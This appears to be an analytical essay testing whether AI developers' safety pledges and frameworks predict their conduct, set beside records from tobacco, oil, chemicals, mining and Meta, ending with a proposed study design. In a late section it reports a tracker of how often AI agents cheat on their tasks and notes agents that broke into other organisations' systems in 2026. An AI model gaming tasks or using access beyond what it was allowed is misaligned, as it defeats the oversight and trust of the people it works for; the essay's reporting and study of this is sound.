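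The paper compares a few commitments with conduct. Six companies, including Mistral, had not published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyberattack danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published that August, no longer contained them. A draft isn't a promise, but anyone who used it to predict how xAI would treat such a model would have been misled.

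xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened their wording in 2025 without a clear explanation. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. DeepMind had defined one threshold with the example of AI research moving at twice its 2020–2024 pace, and replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It's possible that neither company changed its practice. Outsiders lost the means of telling.

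*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) is more critical of OpenAI's April 2025 framework. It examines which actions the framework allows, encourages, requests or demands, and compares the framework's coverage with the 24 risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. OpenAI prioritised parts of three categories for evaluation: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The paper concludes that the framework requests these evaluations but does not demand them. The framework also lets the chief executive reject the advice of OpenAI's internal safety group or decide without consulting it.

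Part of this conclusion follows from the method. Coggins and colleagues call the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no company policy could require anything. They also say that it encourages the release of models with a "medium" capability for severe harm, because OpenAI dropped that label and required no extra safeguards at that level. It would be more accurate to say that the framework permits such releases. They describe Sam Altman as co-leading the board's safety committee, although OpenAI had reorganised the committee without him in September 2024.

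Their point about the chief executive's discretion is stronger, because it is based on the framework's own terms. Stelling and colleagues read the same governance provisions more favourably. They gave OpenAI 90% for having the internal safety group and 90% for the board committee, which can reverse management's decisions. Both readings describe the document accurately. How much protection these bodies give depends on how often the chief executive overrules the group and how often the board then steps in, and neither study had evidence on that.

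SB 53 now makes large developers' safety frameworks legally binding, but it doesn't remove the discretion written into them. If a framework lets the chief executive reject safety advice, the chief executive can do so and still comply with the framework.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known test of a framework concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stricter safeguards, such as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that reached a danger threshold. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, the company wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote let Anthropic lower the required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February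 2026 and made delay depend much more on competitors.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All close competitors have strong safeguards | Pause until the required safeguards are ready | Delay until its own precautions match theirs |
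| A close competitor lacks strong safeguards | Pause, or use the footnote to lower the requirement | No promise to delay |

The new promises of delay cover only "highly capable" models, which Anthropic provisionally defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. The last row of the table matters most, since at least one serious competitor will probably always have weaker safeguards. The practical change there is smaller than the headlines suggested, because the footnote already allowed an exception. To use it, however, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Under the new policy, Anthropic needs no exception, but it must publish regular risk reports, and its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any report that relies heavily on competitors'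 behaviour to justify going ahead.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone could hardly meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

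Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the revision was above all about correcting design flaws. He argued that the old policy put pressure on the company's own risk assessments, because declaring that a threshold had been crossed could trigger requirements the company had no realistic way to meet. He also wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, the dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 can't have started the revision, though it could have affected the timing.

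thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke a promise, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. Max Tegmark told Axios that AI companies had themselves to blame for the race, because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, are more sympathetic. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they note that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

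Anthropic technically revised the promise before having to act on it. The policy had always allowed revisions, and no public evidence shows that the company trained a model past a threshold without the required safeguards. But if a company can withdraw a promise once it becomes burdensome, the promise predicts the company's conduct only until then. The sequence of events in February 2026 also supports the critics. On 10 February Anthropic stated that its latest model had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Two weeks later the new policy dropped that threshold, along with the duty to show that the company had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which addressed some of the same issues.

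Anthropic had previously loosened requirements around the time they took effect. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 safeguards and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the policy's three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work. These changes were small and public, and some were probably sensible, but they mostly brought the policy closer to the company's existing practice.

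The old policy also changed conduct. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to users seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave staff a shared reason to finish it. Anthropic kept this commitment even though it took a great deal of effort, but gave up one that could have stopped it from competing. Christensen and his co-authors expected aspirational talk to motivate staff in this way, although the testimony that it did comes from an insider who helped to devise such policies.

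So far the new policy has a mixed record. Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and published its second on 14 August, just within the limit. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

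### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Computing power is an AI laboratory's scarcest resource, so this looked like a serious commitment, and it was more specific than most safety language.

The team lasted less than a year. One of its leaders, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to the pledged 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Several states now cite the pledge in their suits against OpenAI.

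OpenAI has a technical defence, because the four years run until July 2027 and other teams may have done work that counts. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the new total. OpenAI did not publish its July 2023 total or say how it would count the use of computing power, so outsiders couldn't check the pledge even though it named a number, a purpose and a period. The pledge would still score highly on a measure of specificity that simply rewarded numbers.

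Even so, the available evidence suggests that the pledge was a poor guide to conduct. Anyone who relied on it in 2023 would have expected a well-resourced team to be working in 2025.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Within days of loosening its promise to pause, Anthropic held to another commitment, its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk and cutting its use of Claude. Hours later, Axios reports, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed broad military use, including surveillance of Americans.

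This is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison between the two companies. They expressed similar concerns to the same customer in the same week, and one lost the business while the other gained it. It would have been hard to predict which from their public statements alone. The comparison is imperfect because the full terms offered to each company are not public, and OpenAI may have obtained some of the limits it wanted.

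Suppose a company that means its limits on military use would refuse such terms 80% of the time, and one that doesn't would refuse them 20% of the time. After a refusal, an observer who had thought both equally likely should be 80% confident that the company meant its limits. But the refusal is a costly signal about military use, not about the quality of the company's tests. Anthropic's behaviour that week supports judging each promise separately, since the same executives stood by one and weakened another.

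Anthropic also could not be sure in advance how much harm its refusal would bring, and may have expected to lose a contract rather than receive a damaging designation. There were gains too, as Axios reports that its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. Anthropic then fought the designation in court for months, which is better evidence than the original refusal because by then it knew the consequences. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but that an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's.

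### Measures that do not depend on company text

A fair test of safety language needs an outcome that the company does not report itself. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published such results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios. The table shows these results beside the two audits of company text.

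| Developer | White House commitments | Safety framework | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Companies with stronger frameworks seem to have better-behaved agents, but with only four companies, the pattern could be due to chance. If Gemini 4 Neon represents Google, the companies' order by framework score matches their order by cheating rate, except that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. Four of the 24 possible rankings would match at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result one time in six. Even a perfect match would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so a sample this small could barely pass the usual test of statistical significance.

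Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, although Google had one safety framework. A score for the company's language could not have predicted that gap, whatever caused it. If Flash represents Google in the comparison, xAI moves ahead of Google and the results match the framework scores less closely.

The framework scores and the model tests also differ in date and subject. Stelling and colleagues scored frameworks from 2025, including a policy Anthropic has since rewritten, while Gray Swan tested models from late 2026. Frameworks mainly concern catastrophes, and an agent that cheats on a task may or may not be more likely to contribute to one. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic. A simple count of such incidents would rank the companies with the strongest language last, but it would also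 penalise them for having very capable models and for disclosing the incidents.

A well-funded company can afford both staff who write detailed policies and staff who train models not to cheat. The policies' language would then help an outsider predict the cheating rate without having influenced it. If so, a law requiring a poorly funded company to publish a better framework might improve the framework without reducing cheating.

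Anyone can also check a developer's conduct by comparing a model's release date with the date of its safety report. Google met six of the seven public-reporting indicators in the audit by Wang and colleagues, which ended in December 2024. Three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, describing the release as experimental, and took about three weeks to publish a model card. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Anthropic, which had met all seven indicators, published a long report the day it released Claude Opus 4 that May. Anthropic's record fits its score, but Google published late despite its good score. Google's and OpenAI's excuses both depended on how they classified their own models, which the voluntary commitments left them free to do.

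Staffing figures are harder to use. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That supports the view that OpenAI's priorities had shifted, but it is one person's estimate, and companies can move safety work between teams or rename it. In its old policy, Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security or related tasks. That figure would be easier to check because researchers could estimate the share from staff members' online profiles, though job titles would make the estimate rough.

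None of these measures covers enough companies to reliably detect a correlation between language and conduct. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be strong for this kind of research, researchers would need about 29 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Only 12 had published frameworks for Stelling and colleagues to score. Testing more models from the same four developers adds little information, because models from one company share its staff, methods and policies.

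## Evidence from tobacco, oil, chemicals and social media

Older industries have longer records than AI and more companies to compare. They also have outcomes, such as toxic emissions and mining injuries, that researchers can measure without relying on companies' descriptions of their own precautions.

### After an oil spill

The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. *Intra-industry environmental disclosures in response to the Alaskan oil spill* (Patten, 1992) compared the 1988 and 1989 annual reports of 21 oil companies other than Exxon and found that they wrote more about the environment after the spill. The increase was larger at bigger companies and at part-owners of Alyeska, the consortium responsible for the first response to spills in the area. A general rise in environmental concern that year could explain the overall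 increase, but not the extra increase among Alyeska's owners. However, those owners may have had more to report.

Summerhays and de Villiers (2012), in *Oil company annual report disclosure responses to the 2010 Gulf of Mexico*, describe the text added in 1989 as self-praise. They found a similar pattern after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, when an explosion on a rig drilling for BP killed 11 workers and started a far larger spill than the one in 1989. They sorted the environmental sentences in the annual reports of BP and five competitors into positive, negative and neutral. All six companies wrote more of these sentences, and positive ones increased most. BP also repeated the same statements about its clean-up in several parts of its report without adding detail. Summerhays and de Villiers think the repetition showed every kind of reader the good news while giving future litigants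 little to use. It may also have come from several departments pasting in the same approved paragraph.

Heflin and Wallace, in *The BP Oil Spill*, studied 157 oil and gas companies other than BP. In the year after the spill, these companies wrote more about their plans for dealing with disasters, but no more about environmental spending, liabilities, lawsuits or regulations. Few outsiders can test a disaster plan until the next disaster, whereas auditors examine liabilities. Share prices fell at companies that drilled offshore in American waters, but they fell less at those that had disclosed more about the environment before the spill. Heflin and Wallace infer that investors thought these companies were better prepared, although the study doesn't test whether they were.

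Pressure that builds slowly can have a similar effect. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American companies faced growing demands under the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up toxic waste sites. *Changing superfund disclosure* (2000) compared 95 companies' annual filings for 1986 and 1994 and found that they had expanded their disclosures about Superfund and other environmental matters. Much else changed in those eight years, so the comparison is weaker evidence than Patten's.

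Alciatore and Callaway Dee (2006), in *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, found that oil companies disclosed more during the 1990s as regulators pressed them harder, but that the companies that had disclosed most in 1989 generally still did so in 1998. A difference between two companies may therefore reflect lasting disclosure habits more than pressure. *Voluntary social reporting in three FTSE sectors* followed five British companies from 1975 to 1997 and concluded that threats to legitimacy might explain what they disclosed in some cases but not in others.

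### What moved the advertising budgets

In *Corporate promotion and climate change*, Brulle, Aronczyk and Carmichael (2019) examined what led ExxonMobil, Shell, ChevronTexaco, BP and ConocoPhillips to spend more on advertising between 1986 and 2015. They counted only advertising that promoted the companies' image, excluding advertisements for products or about particular political issues. In 2015 dollars, the five companies together spent an average of $35 million a year until 1996, $102 million from 1997 to 2004 and $217 million from 2008.

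The researchers then tested whether changes in spending followed the previous year's changes in news coverage, congressional activity, public concern about the climate and the industry's reputation. They allowed for economic growth, oil spills and major scientific reports. When Congress considered 100 more bills, hearings and other items on climate change than the year before, the companies spent about $68 million more the next year. An extra 100 news reports preceded a rise of about $15 million. Neither public concern nor major climate reports had a detectable effect. The companies seem to have responded much more to people who could regulate or embarrass them than to the science.

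The estimates are based on only 28 yearly changes. The researchers also had to test news coverage and congressional activity in separate models because the two rose and fell together so closely. The results therefore can't show which mattered more.

Advertising spending peaked at $315 million in 2010, which Brulle and colleagues attribute to a climate bill that the House of Representatives had passed and the Senate was considering. But the Deepwater Horizon spill also happened in 2010, and BP told Congress that it had spent more than $93 million on advertising in the months afterward. The researchers controlled for the volume of oil spilled, but their three models' estimates of the extra advertising from a spill of that size range from roughly $20 million to roughly $125 million. The peak is therefore poor evidence that legislation influences advertising, even if the pattern over 30 years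 is better evidence.

### ExxonMobil's papers and its advertisements

Comparing a company's advertisements with its internal documents and scientific articles can show whether the advertisements match what the company knows. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, Supran and Oreskes (2017) compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed by merging in 1999, including internal papers, scientific articles and editorial-style advertisements from The New York Times. They coded whether each document acknowledged that climate change is real and caused by people, or cast doubt on it.

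One of the two researchers coded every document. Both coded a random 36 as a check and agreed on 93% of the labels for individual passages. To avoid penalising reasonable caution, they excused doubts about whether the planet was warming in documents published up to 1990, and doubts about whether humans were the cause in documents published up to 1995. Those were the years when the UN's climate panel first reached each conclusion.

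In the original sample, 12% of the advertisements that took a position acknowledged human-caused warming and 81% expressed doubt. The table uses the larger set of advertisements from the researchers' 2020 addendum.

| Type of document | Took a position | Of those, acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 of 72 | 83% |
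| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% |
| Advertisements, 1989–2004 | 39 of 457 | 21% |

In *Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'*, Swarup (2020) argued on ExxonMobil's behalf that the researchers had examined less than 3% of the available advertisements and had not clearly distinguished Exxon from Mobil. Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on content analysis.

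The addendum answers the first objection well. Supran and Oreskes searched for more advertisements and examined 1,448, most of which had nothing to do with the climate. Of those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% still expressed doubt. The objection about separate companies is stronger, because the internal papers came mainly from Exxon and the advertisements before 1999 mainly from Mobil. If Mobil's staff had known nothing of the science, the gap would show only that two companies disagreed. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) responds by citing a 1983 Mobil report that described how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet and flood coastal cities. The report also mentioned "considerable scientific uncertainty", so it shows that Mobil knew of the concern but not that it considered the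 matter settled. The objection does not apply to the doubts that the merged company published in 2000.

Supran and Oreskes also point out that ExxonMobil hired Neuendorf to write the review for use in litigation, and that Swarup's comment did not disclose this. That is a good reason to read the review sceptically, but it doesn't refute the review. The original study also had a sponsor, the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has campaigned against ExxonMobil.

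Only four of the 20 internal papers that took a position date from the years when most of the advertisements ran, so comparing the papers with the advertisements partly means comparing different decades. This difference in dates hardly helps the company, because the science became firmer over time and doubt became harder to excuse. The scientific articles published in the same years as the advertisements also differ sharply from them.

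After 2004 ExxonMobil's advertisements expressed less doubt about climate change, but 14 of the 15 that acknowledged it did so only by implication, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. Thirteen of the 15 used the word "risk". A researcher who counted mentions of that word would have recorded an increase in candour, although none of these advertisements said outright that people were warming the planet.

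Ordinary companies also show a gap, though a milder one, between what they say in different channels. *Legitimacy and the Internet* (Patten and Crampton, 2003) compared the annual reports and websites of 62 American companies and found relatively little bad environmental news on the websites.

### The Frank Statement

Tobacco companies provide the best-known case of a public promise that internal documents later undermined. In December 1953, researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused tumours when painted on mice. Tobacco shares fell, and the companies hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers.

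The tobacco companies wrote that they believed their products were not injurious to health. They called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to fund research into smoking and to cooperate with public health authorities. Eleven months earlier, Claude Teague, a chemist at the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, had surveyed the published research for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

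One chemist's survey doesn't prove that every company that signed the statement was lying in 1954, but the later documents are harder to excuse. In 1963 the top lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Litigation was the main way the public learned how far the industry's private statements differed from its public ones. Companies released tens of millions of pages of internal documents as a result of Minnesota's suit and the 1998 settlement between most states and the largest companies. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, in a scheme that began with the meetings that produced the Frank Statement.

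In a narrow sense, the tobacco companies kept their promise to fund research. The committee they set up in 1954, and its successor, gave scientists hundreds of millions of dollars over four decades. But much of the work had little to do with whether smoking caused cancer, and lawyers helped to choose some of the projects. The companies also cited the continuing research as a reason to regard the question as open. An audit like the one of the White House commitments would have credited them for funding research, and an auditor would have needed to know the purpose of the research to discover the problem.

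### Promises, emissions and injuries

Researchers can use the tobacco documents to compare closely what companies said with what they knew, but not to establish how often promises predict conduct. That requires a comparison of many companies, including some that promised nothing. The chemical industry offered such a comparison after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to codes of safe and clean operation.

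In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They compared toxic emissions from more than 3,000 American facilities between 1987 and 1996 with the emissions expected for each facility's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox thought this was because there was no real penalty for members who used the programme's good name without following its codes. The companies supplied the emissions figures themselves, but the law required them to report their emissions.

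In a 2013 study covering 1988 to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for the possibility that members would have done even worse outside the programme. They estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The reason is unclear, but membership may have eased the pressure from neighbours and regulators because they took it as a sign of care.

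Julia Bingler and colleagues studied the wording of promises directly, in an article of 2024. They trained a language model to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports that large companies had published between 2010 and 2020, and to judge whether each was specific. Their measure was

vagueness = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments.

This is roughly the opposite of specificity. Emissions tended to grow faster at companies with vaguer commitments. Companies that publicly endorsed a well-known set of voluntary rules on climate reporting were vaguer than others, while companies that investors had singled out for pressure over their emissions were more specific. The study doesn't show that vague wording causes emissions, and a company that expects its emissions to grow has an obvious reason to avoid exact targets. Wording can still be a useful predictor of emissions growth even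 if it doesn't cause it.

But specific figures aren't always a good sign. *Corporate disclosure of environmental capital expenditures* found that companies that disclosed their spending on environmental equipment had worse environmental records than companies that didn't, and did not improve more afterwards. Most of the sums were too small to matter to investors. Similarly, Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, found that listed American companies with poor environmental records disclosed more information that was financially unimportant and less that was important. A researcher who gives credit for every figure would therefore overrate companies that pad their disclosures.

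The most encouraging result concerns compulsory reports of past events. An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. That summer Congress required companies registered with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports, although the records were already on a government website. A 2017 study by Hans Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to make the new disclosures with mines whose owners did not. At mines covered by the rule, injuries fell by about 13% and citations for safety violations by about 11%, relative to the others. Productivity also fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that owners gave up some productivity to improve safety.

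The effect probably came from putting the information where investors would see it and executives would have to sign it. It can't have come from new information, because the records were already public. The effect might also have arisen because regulators watched large listed companies more closely after the explosion, but the researchers found evidence against explanations like this.

*Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context* reports a related pattern among American oil refiners. Companies that disclosed more legal sanctions, as the law required, committed fewer violations later. This evidence is weaker because companies often improve after an unusually bad year, whatever they disclose.

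### Meta's research and its public figures

Meta is both a social media company and an AI developer, so its record is the closest comparison. Dozens of states sued it in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and had misled the public about the dangers. The internal documents that emerged in court can be compared with Meta's public statements at the time.

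In 2021, one of Meta's regular safety reports estimated that bullying and harassment made up about 0.05% of what people viewed on Instagram. In an internal survey the same year, more than a quarter of users said they had seen bullying there in the past week. Both figures can be correct. If one view in 2,000 contains bullying, a person who sees 665 posts in a week, or fewer than 100 a day, has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one case. Meta could therefore publish an accurate figure that gave parents little idea of what their children were likely to see. The states treated this as deception because Meta had the more useful figure and did not publish it. The published figure would also have scored well for specificity.

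A court filing made public in November 2025 described Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. According to the plaintiffs, Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee had warned that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco companies' conduct.

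Meta said it stopped the work because the method was flawed. The concern is reasonable, since people who give up Facebook know it and may expect to feel better. However, independent economists had published a longer experiment of the same kind in 2020 and found a small improvement in well-being, so the result was plausible. A company confident in its product could have published the study with its reservations.

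In a settlement on 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). Another report puts the maximum at $18 billion (Holt, *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026). Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook (ABC News, *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial*, 2026).

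The lawsuit seems to have changed Meta's obligations far more than how the company describes itself. Meta (2026) presented the settlement, one of the largest in the history of consumer protection, as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens". Someone who read only the announcement could easily mistake the settlement for a partnership. Meta also called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, much as OpenAI responded to the states' suits by asking for rules that cover the whole industry.

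### When warnings help the seller

Tobacco and oil companies spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. Several AI developers have done the opposite, telling legislators, customers and investors that their technology might be catastrophic. This difference limits how well the older cases can be used to predict what AI developers will say, but the difference depends on which danger a developer is talking about.

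The tobacco pattern should carry over best to ordinary harms to users, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to suicidal teenagers. A warning about such harms invites legal claims and gives customers a reason to buy less, as a cancer warning does for smokers. A warning that an AI system could take over the internet may instead increase demand, because it also tells customers that the system is very capable. The states suing OpenAI over ordinary harms accuse it, as tobacco companies were accused, of reassuring customers about a danger it knew of. It isn't yet known whether OpenAI's internal documents support the accusation.

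ExxonMobil expressed more doubt as its audience grew wider, whereas Amodei's public essays are more alarming about catastrophic risk than the risk factors Anthropic's lawyers approved. Differences between AI developers' public and private language are still worth looking for, but researchers shouldn't assume that the public version will be calmer.

An admission of danger is also weaker evidence of a company's honesty in AI than in the other industries. Suppose an honest company would warn the public of a serious danger 90% of the time, and a dishonest company would do so only 10% of the time because warnings reduce its sales. An observer who initially thought the company equally likely to be honest or dishonest should be 90% confident that it is honest if it issues a warning. If warnings also attract customers and a dishonest company would issue them 60% of the time, the observer should be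 only 60% confident.

Tobacco companies eventually benefited from candour. Philip Morris acknowledged on its website in 1999 that there was an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. It later supported a law, passed in 2009, that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, while its competitors complained that the law would protect the market leader. Warnings also helped in court. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette labels blocked some claims that companies had failed to warn smokers. When Philip Morris admitted that smoking was dangerous, almost everyone already knew, so the admission did the company little harm. AI developers began warning of catastrophe long before any had occurred, which makes their candour harder to explain as a legal tactic.

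Scoring those warnings is also difficult. Supran and Oreskes could separate reasonable doubt from misleading doubt because the UN's climate panel had recorded what scientists agreed on and when. There is no comparable consensus on whether advanced AI will escape human control, so a researcher can't code Amodei's estimates as too high or Zuckerberg's optimism as excessive. Tests can provide a standard for narrower questions, such as whether a safeguard fails in long conversations.

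The findings about pressure depend less on whether a company plays danger up or down. Oil companies advertised more when Congress paid attention because they wanted to influence its decisions, and AI developers have the same motive. But Brulle and colleagues measured only how much the companies spent, so their results can't predict whether AI developers would sound reassuring or alarmed. Patten's finding that an accident at one company changes what its competitors write should also apply to AI developers, since a new law would bind all of them.

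The lesson of Responsible Care probably applies to AI developers too, because it concerns penalties rather than tone. The White House commitments also had no penalties, and under SB 53 companies still write most of the obligations that the state enforces. The result from the mines is harder to apply because it depended on investors and executives seeing each mine's record, whereas developers' incident reports under SB 53 are confidential. Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins in a prospectus that executives signed, which is closer to what the mining companies had to do.

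### Industries chosen by their scandals

Researchers know so much about tobacco companies, oil companies and Meta because people sued these companies. People tend to sue companies they already suspect of hiding something, so these are a biased sample of the companies that sell dangerous products.

Relying on documents exposed by litigation can greatly overstate how often industries hide what they know. In a hypothetical group of 100 industries with potentially dangerous products, 20 conceal what they know. Litigation exposes the internal documents of 10 of those 20, but of only 8 of the other 80. Historians would then have 18 industries to study and would find concealment in 10 of them, or 56%, although the true rate was 20%. Within each case, plaintiffs' lawyers also choose which documents to quote, and they rarely quote engineers who thought the company had behaved well.

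This problem is worst for studies that rely on leaked or court-released papers, such as the work on ExxonMobil and the tobacco companies. King and Lenox, Bingler and colleagues, and Christensen and colleagues compared large groups that included companies without any scandal, so their estimates should be closer to what is typical. Patten's bystander companies had caused no spill, but they were responding to one of the most famous accidents of the century. His result may not apply to lesser incidents, which could be why Allmendinger and colleagues found that most AI incidents left companies' risk factors unchanged.

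Industries that kept their promises also attract fewer lawsuits and less attention from historians. In 1975 DuPont, the largest maker of the refrigerants and aerosol gases known as CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It then spent years disputing the evidence and opposing regulation, and a critic could fairly have called the promise empty. In February 1988 three US senators reminded DuPont of the promise, but it refused to stop production. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. A treaty already required manufacturers to halve production, and DuPont was developing substitutes that it hoped to sell, so keeping the promise cost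 it much less than it would have in 1975.

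## A design for measuring shifts across filings, testimony and blog posts

The most useful studies of older industries compared many companies before and after an event. Studies of AI developers have mostly followed one company over time or pooled several years of text from a few companies, so they can't separate the effect of a lawsuit from a change across the whole industry. A team of three could probably do a before-and-after comparison of many AI developers within a year. The design below is a proposal, and the percentages in its worked examples are invented.

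### Step 1: the corpus

The study would cover eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (for xAI) and Mistral. It would track them quarterly from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, to December 2026.

| Channel | What to include | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Securities filings | Risk factors in annual reports, quarterly reports and prospectuses | None from OpenAI or Mistral; SpaceX and Anthropic only from 2026 |
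| Testimony and policy comments | Written statements, answers in transcripts, comments to agencies | Executives testify rarely, and their answers depend on the questions |
| Blog posts | Every post in a company's news, research and safety sections | Companies edit and delete posts; none from Mistral or xAI before 2023 |
| Safety frameworks and model reports | Every published version | Few existed before 2023 |

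Only the blog posts cover all eight companies, so the main test should use them. Mistral and xAI were founded in 2023, so they would join the data in the quarter they began publishing. The filings and testimony would show whether a company describes the same dangers to different audiences. Court papers are useful for dating events but not for measuring wording, because defendants deny nearly everything by default. Essays that chief executives publish under their own names should form a separate channel, since outsiders don't know how far the company's lawyers reviewed them.

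A blog post dated 2023 may contain wording added in 2025. Wilfley and colleagues spot-checked some older versions of OpenAI's pages in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of websites. The team should instead download every archived copy and compare the sentences. It can then date each edit to the interval between the last copy with the old wording and the first with the new. If a state sues on 1 June and the two copies date from 10 May and 20 June, the edit could have come before or after the suit, so the team should leave it out of the main test.

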